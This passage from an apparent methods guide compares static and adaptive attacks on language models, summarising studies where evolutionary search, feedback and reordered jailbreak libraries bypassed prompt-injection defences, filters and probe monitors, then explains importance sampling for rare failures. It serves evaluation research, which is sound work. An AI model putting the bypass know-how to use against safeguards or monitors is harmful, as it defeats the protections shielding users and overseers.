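| The attacker fails even against an undefended target | The attacker is weak, its own model refuses to attack, or the test set-up is broken |
| The attacker finds planted weaknesses and nothing else | The target is strong, or the planted weaknesses are too easy |
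| Two attackers find almost the same flaws | They have found most of them, or they share the same blind spots |
| Success is still rising when the budget runs out | The budget is too small, or false positives are accumulating |
| Success levels off, but a restart reaches new goals | The attacker had become stuck on one idea |

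## Measuring how far static tests understate failure

Testers who trust their judge and attacker can measure how much a static test misses. The simplest measure is the static-adaptive gap, the difference between the success rates of static and adaptive attacks on the same target and goals. Most published comparisons change several things at once, so the gaps they report combine the effect of adaptation with those of more attempts, better-chosen attacks and inside knowledge.

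### A paired experiment

Suppose testers set 100 goals for an attack on the email assistant, each the location of a different meeting. They try six kinds of attack on every goal, against the same version of the assistant, and search the mail log in the same way each time. The assistant starts every attempt with no memory of earlier ones. With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

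| Attack on each goal | Goals reached | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email from a fixed set, sent once | 4% | | |
| The same email, sent 20 times | 7% | 3 points | Repetition |
| 20 different emails from a larger fixed pool | 18% | 11 points | Selection |
| 20 new emails from a model that sees no replies | 25% | 7 points | Fresh writing |
| 20 new emails from the same model, which now sees each reply | 38% | 13 points | Feedback |
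| The same, with a description of the defences | 55% | 17 points | Knowledge |

Feedback accounts for just 13 points of the 51-point gap between the first and last rows, but a paper that compared only those two rows would report the full gap.

Repetition helps because the assistant's replies vary by chance. A larger pool helps because one email may exploit a weakness that the others miss. Testers can also improve the pool by choosing emails that have worked before. Freshly written emails can suit the particular meeting, and the developer cannot have trained the assistant on them.

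To isolate the effect of feedback, testers have to use the same model and instructions in both rows and change only whether the model sees the replies. Knowing the defences may also help an attacker more if it can test its ideas. A seventh attack, with the description of the defences but without replies, would show whether the effects of knowledge and feedback add up or depend on each other.

Using the same goals throughout lets testers compare results goal by goal. Suppose that, out of 100 goals, the model achieved 18 both with and without feedback, 20 only with feedback and 7 only without it. If feedback made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 7 would occur about 2% of the time. Comparing 38% with 25% as if they came from unrelated samples would give a figure of about 5%, which is weaker evidence that feedback matters.

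Attack budgets affect results even when every attack compared is adaptive. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn attacks. The original papers used different judges and allowed different numbers of turns, retries and strategies. Holding these conditions constant substantially changed the ranking, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. Repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could also rival methods designed to invent new ones.

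### Twelve defences

The best-known evidence that static tests mislead comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Eight of the defences protect AI agents against prompt injection, and for these the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. They compared AgentDojo's own attack template, sent once, with their evolutionary search, which had up to 800 queries per goal. Ranges in the table cover four underlying models:

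| Defence | How it works | Fixed template | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | 0–35% | 75–100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 0–35% | 75–99% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 0–33% | 56–90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0–1% | 49–71% |
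| MELON | Compares tool calls in two runs | 0–23% | 71–95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained on attacks | 5% | 96% |
| StruQ | Model trained on attacks | | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | Model trained on attacks | | 100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | | 96–98% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests incoming text with a hidden key | | Bypassed in every case |

The last four defences have no entry for the fixed template because the researchers did not use AgentDojo to test them. For these, they compared their results with those in the original papers, which had used other attacks. RPO's two figures come from a gradient-based attack and an attack trained by reinforcement learning.

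For Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the paper's main text makes the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks look wider than its appendix does. The main text gives success rates "as low as 1%" for fixed attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. In the appendix, 1% is the fixed template's lowest nonzero rate on any model, and under Spotlighting the template succeeded 28% of the time against both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3 70B. The adaptive search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini only 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 69% with sandwiching. For MELON on Llama, the appendix lists only the 95% achieved with a description of the defence and omits the 76% achieved without one. The template succeeded 23% of the time, so the search, with all its extra attempts, added 53 points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19.

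A fixed template can also make unequal defences look the same. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the search succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time and against MELON 89% of the time.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from adaptation, because the search had 800 tries and the template had one per test case. Against undefended GPT-5 Mini, an attack with an independent 0.17% chance of success per try would match the search's rate of about 75% over 800 tries. Sent once in each of AgentDojo's 80 test cases, the same attack would have an 87% chance of never succeeding, and the template never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues did not run 800 independent attempts for comparison, so their results cannot rule out that the extra tries alone explain the gap.

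The researchers also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. This makes sense for finding out whether a defence can be broken. But the defences faced different attacks on different benchmarks, and the researchers warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable. They set no tight limit on computation because they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break.

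The results also depend on which defences were tested. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen cases. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. For Protect AI, they excluded goals that the filter made impossible by redacting the data the attacker wanted, which raises the reported attack success rate. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but filters can reduce the number of ordinary tasks a model completes. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

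The study therefore gives strong evidence that a near-zero score on a fixed attack is a poor measure of security, but much weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from adapting the attack.

### What repetition alone would do

If each try at a goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in T tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. Goals differ in difficulty, so testers have to apply this formula to each goal and then average over all G goals:

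expected success rate = (1/G) · Σ [1 − (1 − p_g)ᵀ]

Applying the formula once to the average p gives too high an answer, because many of the extra successes fall on easy goals that the attacker has already reached. Suppose a test has 21 scenarios and an average success rate of 1% per try. If every scenario is equally vulnerable, fifteen tries at each will break about 14% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁵). If only one scenario is vulnerable, its success rate is 21% per try. The attacker will almost certainly break that one, so the average share of scenarios broken is about 4.6%.

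Real goals differ enough to make this error large. Across the twelve pairings that Hu and colleagues tested, a single attempt succeeded on an average of 8.5% of goals. From that rate, the formula predicts that 120 independent attempts would reach practically every goal, but they reached only 55.9%. Learning during the attack raised that to 72.4%, so repetition accounted for about three-quarters of the total rise from 8.5%, and learning for the rest.

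### Twenty-one scenarios and fifteen rounds

The example with 21 scenarios matches the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, in which success rates rose from 0–1% in the first round to 7.9–16.8% over fifteen rounds. The abstract they presented at ICML 2026 gives 8.3–19.0% instead. Its rates correspond to 121 successes in 945 contests, while the full paper counts 108. The full paper also mentions 13 contests that stopped early on events outside its definition of success. The abstract probably counted these as successes, which would account for the exact difference.

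The first-round rate measures what the same attacker achieves with one try. It isn't the result of a static test, because the attacker writes its first message live. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetition alone could have raised a first-round rate of 1% to as much as 14%, not far below the observed 16.8%. The attacker had no first-round successes against the other two models in 315 contests each, but that is too few contests to rule out a rate of nearly 1%.

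The attacker succeeded in three contests in the first round and in 32 more over the next two, an average of 16 per round. If every round were an independent try of the same kind, new successes would tend to stay level or fall as the attacker used up the easy cases, and a rise this steep would happen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The attacker's later messages were therefore better than its first, though it may have used the first partly to probe.

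The paper's control without feedback, described earlier, also suggests that static tests understate failure, but the benefit of feedback depended heavily on the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 contests with feedback, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. The control used three of the 21 scenarios, and attacks had already succeeded in all three, so the average benefit across all 21 is probably smaller.

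The paper also reports that pooling three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone (up to 2.4 times, according to the abstract). This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the three attackers together had three times as many contests, and any difference in wording made an input distinct. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attackers found 22, 7 and 24 successful inputs, for a pooled total of 53 with no duplicates. Running the best attacker three times might have produced about 70.

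Counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeded gives a better idea of what pooling adds:

| Target | Best single attacker | All three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 scenarios | 7 scenarios |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 scenarios | 9 scenarios |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 scenarios | 12 scenarios |

Jain and colleagues also tested how well successful adaptive attacks work when reused as a fixed list. They saved the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed each sequence three times against every target. The sequences succeeded 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% against the other two. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A list of attacks collected on one model can therefore badly understate the weaknesses of another.

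### When feedback does not help

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found no benefit from feedback in a similar comparison (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They developed probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their attacker had up to ten turns to get a request past the monitor and obtain a harmful answer. After each turn, it received feedback on whether it had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful.

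The researchers ran this attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests. If M of the N first turns succeeded for a request, they estimated that at least one of T independent first turns would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ. Averaged over the requests, this estimated success rate was higher than the adaptive attacker's for every number of turns above one. With only 20 runs per request, the estimate tends to be slightly too low, so the comparison favoured the adaptive attacker, if anything. For example, a request with a 3% chance of success per try would show no successes in 20 runs more than half the time.

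Showing the attacker three random successes and failures from other runs gave it only a negligible lead over independent tries. Optimising the attacker's instructions helped more, raising the success rate of a single turn from 20% to 26%. That is also a form of adaptation, but it happened before the attack, and feedback during the attack still added nothing.

Four groups have compared attackers with and without feedback at the same number of attempts:

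| Comparison | Form of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Earlier messages, replies and scores | 13 of 36 contests won, against none without feedback |
| Wallace and colleagues | Results of earlier attempts | Better than independent attempts, with a generally growing lead |
| Hu and colleagues | Updates to the attacker's weights | 72.4%, against 55.9% without feedback |
| Hu and colleagues | Text, using PAIR and TAP | About 14% and 15%, against 55.9% |
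| Kramár and colleagues | Earlier results, including whether each attempt worked | Slightly worse than independent attempts |

Feedback quality may explain part of the disagreement. Nasr and colleagues found that yes-or-no scores made their search nearly random, and the Gemini test relied mainly on such scores. The attacker's ability probably matters too, as the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 suggests. A record of failures could even hurt performance if it leads a model to keep varying an idea that will never work. Testers should therefore run independent attempts alongside any adaptive attacker and report whichever does better.

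### Choosing from a fixed library

Testers can also get much more out of old attacks by choosing them well. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used a library of 30 published jailbreaks and allowed five tries at each of 100 harmful requests. The library never changed, so the methods differed only in the order in which they tried the attacks. One ranked them by their success on 50 other requests. Another updated that ranking after each request, and a third had a language model choose attacks that suited the request. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one of the five tries succeeded against GPT-5.2:

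| Order of attacks | No added defence | With the LlamaGuard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19% | Not tested |
| Past success | 77% | 19% |
| Past success, updated after each request | 78% | 25% |
| Past success and a language model's choice | 79% | 28% |
| All of these together | 80% | 35% |

Selection alone raised the success rate from 19% to 77%, although another random order might have done better or worse. This increase is as large as many published gaps between static and adaptive attacks, and it required no new attacks and no feedback from the requests under test. A comparison that uses poorly selected old attacks for the static side will therefore exaggerate the value of adapting.

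The filter made the old ranking much less useful. The attack previously ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the seventh became the best. A tester who kept the old order would have concluded that the filter cut the success rate from 77% to 19%. A better order raised the rate to 35%, so at least 16 points of the apparent protection came from trying the wrong attacks. Feedback made little difference while the ranking was accurate, but it became valuable after the defence changed.

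### When static tests overstate failure

Static tests do not always give the lower figure. Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on a list of published jailbreaks and on new attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the purpose, one for each harmful request. These are the shares of attacks that four of the classifiers missed:

| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | Newly written attacks |
|---|---|---|
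| The probe chosen for further tests | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to spot misuse | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| An early probe designed by an automated search | 42.3% | 28.1% |
| A simple linear probe | 70.5% | 47.6% |

A developer with only the published jailbreaks would have rated the chosen probe above Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the new attacks reverse that order. For the last two classifiers, the published jailbreaks were the harder test. The new attacks only hid requests in stories, while the published set included other tricks, such as adding a string of characters. None of the new attacks used feedback from the classifiers, so differences this large can arise even when attackers don't adapt during the attack.

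Cisco, which sells security products for AI, reports that attacks on 15 commercial models succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% of the time in conversations of several turns. In most of its examples, the rate was higher in conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 2.74% to 24.68%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18.10% to 73.35%. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, and Nova Lite's rate was almost 35 points lower in conversations. Cisco used different sets of prompts for the two tests, so these differences reflect both the extra turns and the different goals. The results show that a single-prompt score is a poor guide to a conversation score, but they do not measure the effect of adaptation.

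A longer conversation can work against the attacker because the target remembers it. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the target started each round fresh, but 17 when the target could see the earlier rounds. The attacker used the same instructions in both cases, and they assumed a target with no memory. When the instructions were rewritten for a continuing conversation, the attacker won only 8 of 54.

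An adaptive attacker that sends the static test's attacks first, and adapts only after they fail, should reach at least as many goals as the static test, apart from chance. The static attempts have to count towards its budget. Testers can then attribute any further goals to the later attempts.

### Why there is no standard multiplier

It would be convenient to multiply a static score by some fixed number to estimate the adaptive one. The studies described here give no basis for such a number:

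| Comparison | Lower-effort or older attack | Newer or longer attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defence (Nasr and colleagues) | 35% | 100% | 2.9 |
| MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting (Nasr and colleagues) | 1% | 99% | 99 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence (Nasr and colleagues) | 0% | 75% | Undefined |
| Chosen probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 2.4% | 42.5% | 18 |
| Simple linear probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.7 |
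| GPT-5.4 (Cisco) | 2.74% | 24.68% | 9 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Cisco) | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.2 |

Part of the variation comes from the arithmetic. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a static rate of 35% can grow by a factor of at most 2.9. Small static rates make the ratio unstable. A rate of 1% in 80 cases is a single success. One more would have cut the ratio of 99 roughly in half, and one fewer would have left it undefined. Adding a small number to the static rate to avoid dividing by zero does not help, because the number the tester chooses then determines the ratio.

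The rest of the variation is real, because the ratio depends on how old the fixed attacks are, whether the developer trained on them, how many attempts each side had, what the attacker could see, and how much the goals differ in difficulty. A developer can raise the ratio by tuning the target to the static test, which lowers the static rate without changing the adaptive rate.

Testers should report both success rates, the attempt budget for each, and the difference in percentage points with an uncertainty interval. A list of the goals that only one of the attacks reached is even more useful, because it shows the developer what the static test missed.

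### What zero successes mean

Static tests of well-defended systems often produce no successes at all. If the true success rate per try is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 failed emails, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate for emails of that kind is below about 3%. But at a rate of 3% per try, an attacker with another 100 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The same holds for any number of tries, so testers who see only failures cannot rule out a likely success in a second run of the same length.

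The bound also assumes that the tries are independent. If the 100 emails are ten ideas worded ten ways each, and all the wordings of an idea tend to fail together, the test is closer to ten tries than to 100, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, six scenarios had no successes against any of the three models. With only 15 contests per model, the true success rate against any one model could still be as high as 18%.

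Some of those zeros also depended on the definition of success. In one scenario, the target had to keep assessments of suppliers confidential, and the main check found no leaks in 45 contests. A broader check that searched the whole reply found protected text in 24 of them, although some replies may only have repeated text the attacker had supplied.

Above all, the bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. AgentDojo's template failed all 80 times against undefended GPT-5 Mini, which puts the template's success rate below about 4%, yet the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time. Both results can be correct because they measure different attackers, just as the Vietnam-era missile tests measured performance only against drones that flew straight. To show that an attacker's success rate is below 0.1% per try, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row from that attacker,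 and another 3,000 after any change to the attacker or the target.

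## Estimating failure rates in ordinary use

The failure rate in ordinary use is the share of real interactions in which the target fails. An adaptive attacker's success rate can be hundreds of times higher, because the attacker looks for weak spots that ordinary users seldom reach. A developer therefore cannot determine the failure rate in ordinary use from the attacker's success rate alone.

Suppose the email assistant sometimes reveals a private meeting's location when someone asks it to forward a long thread containing a calendar invitation. One in 1,000 requests is of this kind. The assistant leaks the location in half of such requests and never in any others, so its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.05% (0.001 × 0.5).

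A random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests would contain no failure about 61% of the time (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰), giving an estimated failure rate of zero. An attacker that has found the weakness and aims half its tries at it would get a leak on 25% of its tries, which is 500 times the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Reweighting the attacker's failures

Importance sampling recovers the failure rate in use from the attacker's results. It weights each failure by how likely ordinary use is to produce that input, compared with the attacker. Let p(x) be the probability that ordinary use produces input x, q(x) the probability that the attacker does, and f(x) the chance that the target fails on x. The failure rate in use is

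μ = Σ p(x) · f(x),

while the attacker's success rate is Σ q(x) · f(x). Multiplying and dividing each term of μ by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x).

This is now an average over the attacker's inputs, with each failure multiplied by the weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x). After n tries, the estimate is

μ ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the target failed on try i and 0 if it did not. For 1,000 attacks on the email assistant, the calculation looks like this:

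| Kind of request | Share of ordinary use | Share of attacks | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding a thread with an invitation | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.5 by 1,000 tries gives 0.05%, the correct rate. With random variation, the estimate would usually fall between 0.045% and 0.055%. A random test would need about 670,000 requests to be as precise.

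### Wrong weights and missed weaknesses

The calculation depends on knowing what ordinary users do. If people forward such threads in one request out of 200, the true failure rate is 0.25%, but a tester who still assumes one in 1,000 will report 0.05%. Running more attacks would not correct this error, though it would make the estimate look more precise.

Weights for broad categories can also hide differences within them. Suppose the attacker learns to pick the worst threads, on which the assistant fails 90% of the time. The weighted estimate rises to 0.09%, although nothing has changed for ordinary users.

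A missed weakness causes a different error. Suppose the assistant also leaks a location in half of all requests that mix two languages, which make up one request in 500. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the true failure rate, bringing it to 0.15%, but the estimate stays at 0.05% if the attacker never mixes languages. Importance sampling works only if the attacker has some chance of trying every kind of input that could cause a failure in ordinary use.

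In practice, the attacker needs more than a tiny chance of producing a failure. If it mixes languages once in 10,000 tries, a test of 1,000 tries will contain no failures from mixed languages 95% of the time. When one does occur, its weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 2%. The average estimate over many tests would be correct, but the estimate from almost any single test would be badly wrong.

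Testers can limit this problem by drawing half the inputs from ordinary use and half from the attacker, so that no weight can exceed 2. In a test of 5,000 tries, the 2,500 ordinary requests would have a 92% chance of exposing the second weakness.

### Rare failures of trained agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) applied importance sampling to two agents trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing and failed if the body fell over.

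The standing agent typically fell only once in 110,000 runs, which gave an attacker almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore used data from earlier in the agents' training, when they failed more often, to train a program that predicts which starting conditions are dangerous. They used its predictions to choose the tests:

| Task | Random tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: runs to find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 |
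| Standing: runs to find one failure (median agent) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing: runs to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of runs needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Guidance helped far more with finding a failure, which takes only one dangerous starting condition, than with estimating the rate, which requires a sample of all the ways the agent can fail.

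The program drew starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and kept each one with probability √f̂(x), where f̂(x) is the predicted chance of failure. It then weighted each failure in proportion to 1/√f̂(x). A tester therefore needs only ordinary cases and a rough predictor of failure, not a formula for p(x).

The predictor has to learn from versions of the agent that fail in the same kinds of ways as the finished one. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five standing agents.

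### The most likely way to fail

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The attacker chose how the simulated pilots flew, except when they were following the system's instructions. It succeeded if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

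For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model built from US radar data supplied the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of each manoeuvre xₜ in situation sₜ. The attacker looked for a sequence that ended in a near-collision and had the largest possible product

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

Its reward at each step was the logarithm of the manoeuvre's probability, so it scored lower for implausible manoeuvres. At the end it received a bonus if the aircraft had nearly collided, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between them.

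The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system gave every pilot the same climb rate, so the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

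The 18% is not a collision rate. In about six million simulated encounters based on the same radar model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%. Adaptive stress testing cannot estimate that rate because it looks for the single most likely failure from each starting position and does not add up the probabilities of the others. Its probability estimates also depend on the model used, which in this case left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic and so exaggerated the chance of a sudden climb or descent towards another aircraft.

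The method can also compare two systems by searching for cases where only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor did. A developer could use this approach to find requests that a new version of an AI system handles worse than the old one.

### Traffic that creates dangerous moments

Crashes are so rare that a self-driving car might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before testers could measure its crash rate. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations more often. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how the researchers drove real cars among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They trained the virtual vehicles only on moments that required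 a reaction. The article reports 99.99% fewer test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000.

In the group's method, the other vehicles mostly behave as they would in real traffic. At a critical moment, the simulator raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, and records by how much. Suppose real drivers would cut in once in 10,000 such moments, and the simulated driver does so once in ten. A crash that follows is weighted as a thousandth of a crash. The weights stay manageable because the simulator changes only a few decisions. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that predefined scenarios cannot give a crash rate, because they do not occur in the proportions found in real traffic.

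An adversary designed around the wrong car can miss crashes. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tested three simulated cars while they overtook other vehicles. To decide which moments were critical, the adversary relied on a stand-in, a simple driving program whose behaviour the researchers knew. When the stand-in was more cautious than the car under test, the estimate failed to reach the true crash rate, probably because the adversary neglected situations in which only the tested car would crash. Using three stand-ins with different driving styles solved the problem for all three cars:

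| Source of traffic | Tests for car 1 | Tests for car 2 | Tests for car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated traffic | 123 million | 70 million | 157 million |
| Adversary with three stand-ins, mixed equally | 4.5 million | 1.9 million | 5.7 million |
| Adversary with the mixture adjusted to each car | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 3.7 million |

These savings, by factors of 27 to 46, are far smaller than those reported for the 2023 system, but the tasks were different.

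Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an independent body run this kind of test before self-driving cars enter service in large numbers. They would combine it with a fixed set of scenarios, much like a driving test for people. They cite a finding that more than 90% of self-driving car crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand, so an adversary that creates only extreme situations could miss common failures. The weights mean little unless the simulated traffic is realistic. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the simulated traffic reproduced realistic crash rates and crash types.

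### Forecasting from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extrapolation instead of reweighting. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so each request has its own probability of producing a failure. The researchers measure this probability for a small sample of requests and use the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger sample.

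Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

where the constants C and k come from the ten riskiest requests in the sample. Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for one request in 10,000, and about 2% for one in 100,000.

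In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the worst request's risk among 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings of the same answer.

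The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when usage changes, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. Their test samples were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests.

### Rare answers to a fixed request

Importance sampling works better for a language model's answers than for its users' requests. The model determines how likely each answer is, so a tester with access to its probabilities can calculate exact weights.

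In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model. They matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Judge errors may account for part of this rise, because even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests.

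In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the tests that were easiest to verify. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on the small model GPT-2, an average of about 95% of them fell within a factor of 16 of the true value. The researchers also warn that a copy trained too hard may concentrate on a few easily found failures and miss the rest.

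*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model rather than an altered copy. It periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

All three methods estimate how often a given request leads to a failure. To get the failure rate in use, testers also need to know how often people make each request.

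### Why traffic is easier than language

Requests to a language model have no structure comparable to that of a driving simulation. A simulated car at a critical moment has a position, a speed and a small range of possible manoeuvres, and researchers have large records of how real drivers behave. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling over a language model's inputs requires the exact probability of each input. The method also often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, so its estimate falls to zero.

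Developers could train a model to imitate their users and use it to estimate p(x), but small errors in its word probabilities would multiply. If the model made every word in a 200-word email 5% too likely, it would overstate the probability of the whole email by a factor of about 17,000 (1.05²⁰⁰).

Grouping similar requests does not solve the problem, because slight rewording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around the target's safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. A tester who put both versions in one category would need to know how often people use each.

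A developer with a product already in use can avoid calculating p(x) by adapting the method of Uesato and colleagues. The developer would draw requests from its logs, test those that a predictor rates as risky more often, and weight the failures to correct for the extra testing. This should work if the logs are representative and the predictor gives every request some chance of selection. However, a new product has no logs, and usage may change when the developer adds a feature. The method also doesn't cover an attacker that writes its own messages, because nobody knows how likely ordinary users are to send them.

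### When attackers respond

Importance sampling treats the distribution of ordinary use, p(x), as fixed while the tester changes the inputs. That is reasonable for most road traffic, since other drivers are not trying to cause a crash. But real attackers choose their inputs after learning how the target behaves, so p(x) depends on the target's weaknesses and changes when the developer fixes one.

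Suppose the email assistant handles a million ordinary requests a month and fails on 0.05% of them, or 500. It also faces 200 attacks, of which 25% succeed, adding 50 failures. The combined failure rate is about 0.055%. Then someone publishes the weakness, and the number of attacks rises to 20,000. At the same success rate, attacks cause 5,000 failures, and the combined rate becomes about 0.54%, although the assistant has not changed.

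Reweighting the first month's results could not have predicted this, because attacks of that kind were rare then and had small weights. Forecasts from small samples have the same problem, because a failure that one person in a million would trigger by accident becomes common once attackers can copy it.

### Separate rates and the cost of a first success

Developers should therefore report one failure rate for ordinary users and another for each kind of attacker. If N is the number of ordinary requests, μ their failure rate, A the number of attacks and s the attackers' success rate, then

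expected failures = N · μ + A · s.

Testers can estimate μ from logs or with importance sampling, and s with an opposing force. They should state A as an assumption and try several values, because A is the number most likely to change suddenly. The two kinds of failure may also cause different amounts of harm. An accidental leak to a colleague is probably less serious than a leak to a criminal who wanted the information.

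When nobody can estimate A, a more useful measure is often the average number of tries, or amount of money, an attacker needs to succeed for the first time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the average is 1/p tries.

The average number of tries per success has to include tries spent on failed attacks. Suppose an attacker pursues 100 goals with up to 100 tries at each. It reaches 40 goals after an average of ten tries each and uses all 100 tries on each of the other 60, for a total of 6,400 tries, or 160 per success. Counting only the successful attacks would give ten. At five cents a try, each success costs $8, which would not deter a criminal who can sell the information for $1,000.

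The cost should also include preparation. If building the attack tool cost $20,000, the first success costs about $20,008 and each later one costs $8. The $20,008 figure matters for an attacker working alone, and the $8 figure for anyone who obtains a copy of the tool.

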